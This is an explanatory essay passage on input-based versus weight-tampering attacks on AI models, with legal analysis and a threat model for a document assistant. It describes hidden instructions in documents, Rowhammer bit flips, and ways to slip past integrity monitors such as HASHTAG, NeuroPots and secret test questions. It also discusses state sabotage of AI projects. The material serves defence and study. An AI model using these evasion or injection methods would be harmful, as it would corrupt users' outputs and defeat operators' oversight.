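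German law limits ordinary fraud to deceiving people and has a separate offence for manipulating computers. Section 263 of the Criminal Code requires the offender to cause or maintain an error, which German lawyers understand as a person's mistaken belief. Section 263a, on computer fraud, instead requires the offender to influence the result of a data-processing operation, for example by using incorrect data or setting up the program incorrectly, and to cause a financial loss by doing so. A crafted input and an altered model might therefore lead to the same charge.

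Section 303b, on computer sabotage, covers serious disruption of data processing that matters substantially to someone else. Here too, the offender can alter the data or the equipment, or enter data intending to cause harm. An input that overloads a model could fall under this section even though it changes no weights. German law thus separates financial trickery from disruption, but an offender can commit either through the input or through the system.

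The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Flipping bits in a model's weights seems to qualify. It is less clear whether putting stickers on a stop sign does, because the answer may depend on whether "integrity" refers to stored data or to reliable outputs. A prosecutor would also have to show that the attacker transmitted something to the computer, and putting a sticker on a sign doesn't fit that description well.

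Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used this statute in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* as a case study of a growing gap between law and technical practice. They worried about the uncertainty that would follow if hacking now included tricking. SC Media, reporting on a later talk at the Black Hat security conference, likewise said that attacks such as evasion and poisoning varied widely in how likely they were to be illegal.

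*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) considers whether each attack violates the traditional technical idea of authorised access. It counts a backdoor planted by a malicious supplier as a violation, and also an attack on a model while somebody downloads it. It does not count crafted inputs, because the attacker prepares them elsewhere and submits them just as a legitimate user would.

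Poisoning does not fit a simple division between inputs and weights, because it uses inputs to change the weights. Siva Kumar and colleagues find no unauthorised access in it. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, so the people who corrupted it needed only ordinary accounts. A law based on unauthorised access could therefore miss an attack that changes a model's weights.

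### Doing without the word

Even if the critic is right that nobody can deceive a model, the conclusion that the attacker "can only make it malfunction" conflates errors produced by the function the model learned with errors caused by tampering. The clean-copy comparison can distinguish the two without any assumption about beliefs.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) takes a similar approach to assertion. If a chatbot's statements are not assertions because it lacks intentions, one can call them "quasi-assertions", and it remains an open question whether they differ from assertions in any way that matters. Anyone who dislikes "deceive" can say "quasi-deceive" or use the established term "evade".

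Replacing "deception" with "attack through the input" would hide a difference between attacks, at least for language models. The broader term covers a false note in an assistant's memory, an instruction hidden in an email and a puzzle that wastes computing time, but only the note works by getting the model to treat a falsehood as true. A developer might reduce that risk by having the assistant check claims against other sources. Those checks would not stop the assistant from wasting computing time on the puzzle or obeying an instruction that contains no false statement.

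## What the distinction changes in a threat model

A company that runs a model has to decide which attackers to plan for and how much to spend on stopping them. To do this, it needs to know whether an attacker can change the model or only its input, but it doesn't have to settle whether anyone can truly deceive a machine.

Suppose a company sells an assistant built on a language model to other firms, whose employees use it to summarise contracts, answer questions about documents and handle email. The company runs the assistant on 20 of its own servers. Each server has its own copy of the weights in memory, and each request goes to whichever server is free.

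### One assistant, two attackers

Some attackers can only submit text. They might be customers, or outsiders who email a document to a user of the assistant. Others can change the weights, either in the stored file or in a server's memory. They might be employees, intruders with a stolen password, or people who run their own software on that server and use Rowhammer.

| | Attacker who can only submit text | Attacker who can write to weights or memory |
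|---|---|---|
| Access needed | An account, or a document that a user will give the assistant | A program on the server, a stolen password or a job at the company |
| Main cost | Writing the text and trying it out | Getting in, and perhaps finding which bits to change |
| Users affected | Mostly those whose requests include the text | Anyone whose request reaches an altered server |
| Duration | While the text stays in the input or in stored notes | Until somebody reloads or restores the weights |
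| Immediate repair | Remove the text | Restore a verified copy |
| Lasting repair | Retrain the model or limit what it may do | Close the route the attacker used |

These entries describe typical cases. Corrupting the memory of one server affects about 5% of requests, while altering the master file affects every server that loads it. A hidden instruction on a popular web page could reach more users than one corrupted server.

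The company should also be wary of assuming that an attacker will make only small changes. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) criticises research on crafted inputs for making this assumption. It points out that computer permissions are often all or nothing, so someone who can write to a file can usually change all of it. Likewise, an outsider who emails a contract can write every word of it. Rowhammer is an exception, because the attacker can flip bits only in weak memory cells.

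The biggest practical difference is in the repair. Spring and colleagues, who work on software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish a fix, which removes a flaw, from a mitigation, which makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. In 2020 they knew of no fix for crafted inputs. One of their examples is a T-shirt whose pattern hides the wearer from software that detects people. The owner of such a system could enforce a dress code or switch to infrared cameras, but neither would correct the model. A similar mitigation for the assistant would be to stop it from sending email to outside addresses.

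Restoring a clean copy of the weights removes the damage, but the attacker may be able to repeat it. In experiments on a desktop computer, Abumandour and colleagues searched the memory for weak cells once, then reused the same blocks each time the model loaded. The blocks ended up in the intended places in all 16,500 loads. A model that is only restarted could therefore fail again. A lasting repair would be to run the model on a machine that no stranger's software shares, or to physically separate the memory of different programs. Abumandour and colleagues cite one system that separates memory this way and uses 7.2% more of it on average.

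### Checking the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method nobody knows how to build a different file with the same hash. If the company records the hash of the approved weights somewhere safe, it can recalculate the hash later and compare the two.

Signing a model adds proof of where it came from. The publisher signs the model's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This protects a customer from a file that somebody has swapped or altered, but not from a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it.

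Attestation extends the check to a running machine. Protected hardware measures the software, and perhaps the weights, at start-up and sends a signed report to a remote party. The company's customers could use the report to confirm that a server started with the approved model. The report doesn't cover later changes, so the hardware would also have to protect the memory or keep measuring it.

The same problem limits a hash of the file on disk. To run the model, a server copies the weights from disk into memory and calculates with that copy. If a bit in memory flips afterwards, the answers may change, but the file and its hash stay the same. In the attack that Abumandour and colleagues demonstrated, the attacker's program has no access to the model file and corrupts the weights only after the server has loaded them. None of the four language models crashed in these tests, so a crash would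 not have warned the owner either.

The company therefore has to check the copy in memory too, and keep checking while the model runs. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, review several ways to do this:

- RADAR stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. Its developers report that it detects 96.1% of attacks and adds less than 1% to the computation. An attacker who can also flip a bit in the checksum can defeat it.
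- HASHTAG compares hashes taken before deployment with new ones taken while the model runs. It reportedly detected every attack on ResNet-18.
- NeuroPots plants decoy weights that look like good targets and watches those. This takes less work than checking the whole network.

Abumandour and colleagues argue that defences such as HASHTAG and NeuroPots are suited to stopping attackers who search for the most harmful bits. HASHTAG checks the layers that a gradient search would choose, and NeuroPots relies on the same search to lead the attacker to its decoys. An attacker who flips bits at random in the small high-precision arrays may avoid both. Hashing everything in memory would detect these flips, but it takes longer, and the model can still give wrong answers between checks.

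Velčický and colleagues propose making each weight harder to change instead. In ordinary 4-bit storage, a single flip can turn a weight of 5 into −3. Their encoding spaces the values further apart, so that this change takes seven flips. On average, attacks on 8-bit models needed 11 to 12 times as many flips. The encoding uses at least 50% more memory and covers only the 4-bit or 8-bit weights, so it would not protect arrays stored in other formats.

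Another approach is to run a smaller checking model beside the main one and repeat the calculation whenever they disagree. Abumandour and colleagues tested one such system, DeepDyve, after flipping 20 bits in each model. It flagged more than 96% of inputs, compared with 9% in normal operation. Repeating the calculation did not correct the answers, because the main model was still corrupted. The checker is useful as an alarm if someone then restores the weights.

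Error-correcting memory repairs many bit flips automatically, though TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that the GPUThor attack caused errors even with error correction switched on. Error correction also doesn't protect against an attacker who writes to memory through normal channels, as in the Eclypsium demonstration, because the memory calculates new check bits for any data written to it.

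All of these defences concern tampering. If someone hides an instruction in a contract, every hash and signature will still match.

### Defending against crafted inputs

Adversarial training helps most against attacks that resemble the crafted inputs used in training. Certified robustness provides a proof that the model's prediction will stay the same, but only for input changes up to a stated size.

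The 100-feature classifier from the earlier sections shows how such a proof works. The absolute values of its weights add up to 10, so changing every feature by at most ε shifts the score by at most 10ε. An input that scores 3 therefore keeps its label under any change smaller than 0.3 per feature, while an input that scores 0.4 is guaranteed to keep its label only under changes smaller than 0.04. These guarantees hold for every attack within the limits, including attacks not yet invented.

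The limit on an attacker's changes is harder to choose for documents. A proof that changing any five words will not alter the assistant's answer does not cover an attacker who adds a paragraph. Companies therefore also screen inputs, for example by having another model check a document for instructions before the assistant receives it. The screening model can miss unusually worded instructions, and it may not flag a false statement that contains no instruction.

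Restricted permissions limit what happens after the model makes a mistake. Ordinary software outside the model could block all email to unfamiliar addresses or ask the user to approve each message. If the assistant obeys a hidden instruction to forward passwords, the software stops the email. It would also stop a tampered model from sending that email, unless the attacker had changed the software too. But permissions don't prevent a false summary, which does harm when somebody believes it.

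A model that resists crafted inputs may still be easy to damage. The certificate for the input that scores 3 covers only the original weights. The damaged weight of 1000 from an earlier section could lower that input's score to about −997.

A high score protects this classifier against small changes to the weights. If every weight changes by at most δ, the score of an ordinary input changes by at most 100δ, so an input that scores 3 keeps its label as long as each weight changes by less than 0.03. Tsai and colleagues' experiments on attack-resistant models suggested that even this protection may not carry over to deep networks.

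### How many test questions it takes

The company can also check for tampering by comparing the model's answers over time. It records the approved model's answers to a set of test questions, asks the deployed model the same questions from time to time, and investigates any difference. The recorded answers don't have to be right, since the aim is to find out whether the model has changed.

If tampering alters a share p of ordinary answers, and the company picks n test questions at random from ordinary ones, the chance that at least one answer differs is

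1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of ordinary answers altered | Chance that 100 tests reveal it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

A test of 100 questions is therefore enough to detect general damage, but it will probably miss a narrow change. Suppose the assistant answers a million requests a day and an attacker has altered 0.01% of the answers, or 100 a day. If the company asked 100 new test questions every day, it would take about 100 days on average to notice the change, and by then users would have received about 10,000 altered answers. If it repeated the same 100 questions every day and missed the change on the first day, it would keep missing it.

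The tests also have to reach every server. If the company spreads 100 questions evenly over its 20 servers, each gets only five. Those five have about a 23% chance of detecting tampering that alters 5% of the answers on one server. Sending all 100 questions to each server takes 20 times as many tests but brings that chance back to 99.4%.

Comparing scores instead of labels makes each test more sensitive. The narrow weight change described earlier alters only about 3% of the 100-feature classifier's labels, so 100 tests that compare labels would detect it about 95% of the time. But it shifts the score of about 92% of inputs, so two tests that compare scores would detect it 99% of the time. For a language model, the company could record the probabilities of the next words as well as the words.

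Even sensitive tests may miss a backdoor if none of the questions contains the trigger. An attacker who knows the test questions can also search for bit flips that don't change the model's answers to them, so the company should keep the questions secret and change them regularly.

Spring and colleagues point out that someone who corrupts the test data could make a sound model seem to be getting worse, which might lead the owner to waste time and money retraining it. The company should therefore keep a hash of the test questions and recorded answers, as it does for the weights.

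### Diagnosing an unexplained error

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's contract. The summary gives the notice period as 90 days, but the contract says 30. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Take the server out of use and save the contents of its memory before a restart can erase any flipped bits.
2. Collect everything the model received, including the contract, the user's request, any stored notes and the settings.
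3. Run this input 20 times on the suspect server and 20 times on a clean copy, subject to the conditions for that comparison set out earlier.
4. Look for suspicious text in the input, remove it, and repeat both sets of runs.

Each row of the table covers a different cause and shows how many of 20 runs produced a wrong summary. The results are invented.

| Likely cause | Suspect server, full input | Suspect server, text removed | Clean copy, full input | Clean copy, text removed |
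|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted input | 18 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Altered model | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary mistake | 18 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Crafted input and altered model together | 18 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If the input caused the problem, the investigator should find out who added the text and which other users received it, then delete the text from the document and from any notes the assistant has saved.

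If the model has changed, the investigator next compares the saved memory and the file on disk with the approved weights. An altered file suggests that somebody had write access to it, and the other 19 servers may have loaded the same file. If the file is sound and only one server gives the wrong answer, the fault is probably in that server's memory, chips or software. It might still be an accident, because a flipped bit looks the same whether an attacker or a failing memory chip caused it. The investigator therefore also has to test the hardware and find out what other programs were running on the machine.

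An ordinary mistake may come from something as simple as a contract that mentions two notice periods. The company might retrain the model or warn users to check dates, but it has no attacker to look for.

In the last row, neither cause alone explains the error. The clean copy mostly ignores the hidden text, and the suspect server makes few errors without it. An attacker might produce this result by altering the weights so that the model follows instructions in documents more readily. The company then has to restore the weights and remove the text. If the investigator had skipped step 4, the clean copy's low error rate would have suggested that tampering was the only cause, and the text would still be in the contract.

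### Planning for outcomes or for routes

Since attackers can combine routes, somebody might object that the company is asking the wrong question. Its customers care whether their email leaks, not whether the attacker used a hidden sentence or a flipped bit. On this view, a threat model should list the outcomes the company wants to avoid and leave the routes to specialists.

The objection is right that a threat model should start with the harm to be prevented. A company that starts with a list of known attacks may miss whatever the list omits. The NIST taxonomy, for example, excludes attacks on the platforms that models run on. Starting with a harm, such as "private email reaches a stranger", leads the company to consider every way it could happen.

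But the company still has to buy defences for each route separately, and it can't set priorities from the outcome alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that it estimates a 10% chance of a leak through crafted text in the next year and a 0.1% chance of one through altered weights. Perfect protection of the weights would reduce the total risk from about 10.1% to 10%. Screening and permissions that stopped nine in ten text attacks would instead reduce it to about 1.1%. Another company, which lets strangers run programs on the same machines as its model, might have the opposite priorities.

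Listing defences by route of attack understates the value of those that help on both routes. Restricted permissions are one example. Good records are another, since the investigator in the contract case could do little without a full copy of the input.

### What Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act lists

Lawmakers have faced the same choice. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide university admissions. The company's assistant might count as high-risk if a university used it to rank applicants, but probably not if it only summarised contracts.

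Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must withstand unauthorised third parties who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". This is a rule about outcomes, and it seems broad enough to cover both attackers. The paragraph then turns to weaknesses specific to AI. As the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows, it calls for measures, where appropriate, against:

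- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning);
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning);
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion);
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The list includes crafted inputs but not changes to the weights of a deployed model. The closest entry, on model poisoning, refers to components used in training, which an attacker does not alter by flipping bits in a running server.

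The law may still cover such attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the list is not exhaustive. They find the term "model flaws" vague, with no established meaning in machine learning, and suggest reading it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

Under one proposed test, a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a program that follows hand-written rules would remove it. Vulnerability to stickers on a stop sign might be AI-specific by this test, depending on the rules. Vulnerability to Rowhammer seems not to be, because an attacker could also flip bits in a program with hand-written rules. On this reading, bit flips fall under the general duty at the start of Article 15(5) rather than under its list of AI-specific vulnerabilities. A provider who treated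 the list as complete could spend heavily on adversarial training and never check the weights in memory.

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4), on errors and faults, as covering accidental causes, and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate ones. A bit that flips because a memory chip is failing therefore falls under Article 15(4), and the same bit flipped by an attacker falls under Article 15(5), although a backup copy of the weights helps with both. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the wording differs because a provider has more control over faults than over attackers.

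One reading of Article 15(5) also supports planning by route. On this reading, providers must assess each component and not just the system as a whole, because the article names training data, pre-trained components, models and inputs separately.

### Sabotage as a state strategy

A threat model usually describes attackers whom the owner wants to stop. In the 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states use the threat of attack. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would alarm its rivals, who would threaten to sabotage the project. They argue that, with the right rules, such threats could deter states from racing to build it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

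The attacker in this threat model is a rival state with spies, hackers and weapons. It might corrupt training runs, attack data centres or cut off the supply of chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are now vulnerable to all of this, because their data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and security at most laboratories is lax.

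The proposal depends on degradation rather than deception. A rival that fears a capable model wants the project to fail or fall behind, so it gains little from making the model misread one document, which would leave the model just as capable. Most of the possible targets are outside the model. Destroying a data centre, for example, stops the training without any clever change to the weights, and checking hashes would not prevent it.

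Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues, who object that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged. It may therefore carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose finishing the project would cost c, success would be worth V, and the project has a chance s of surviving sabotage. If the state would lose only the project to sabotage, carrying on is worthwhile whenever sV is greater than c. A state that expects superintelligence to bring it dominance will value success very highly, so even a small chance of survival could be enough. To deter it, rivals would have to make s tiny or threaten a further penalty.

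Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the proposal can be useful even if a state carries on. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Its rivals could steer it towards safer methods by threatening the riskiest ones most heavily, above all letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. If the state ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race whatever the consequences if it expected such a strong response.

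This reply is a partial concession, because slowing a project down achieves less than preventing it. The claim that states would back down is a judgement about how governments behave, and the essay contains no direct test of it. Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would carry this risk and that better monitoring between rivals would reduce it.

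The company with the document assistant has good reason to make tampering as hard as it can. Under MAIM, however, states should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence works only while the projects remain vulnerable. Checking the weights of a deployed assistant is unlikely to alarm anyone. But a laboratory that secured its most advanced training runs against criminals and careless insiders would also make them harder for a foreign state to sabotage, and that state might not believe this was unintended.
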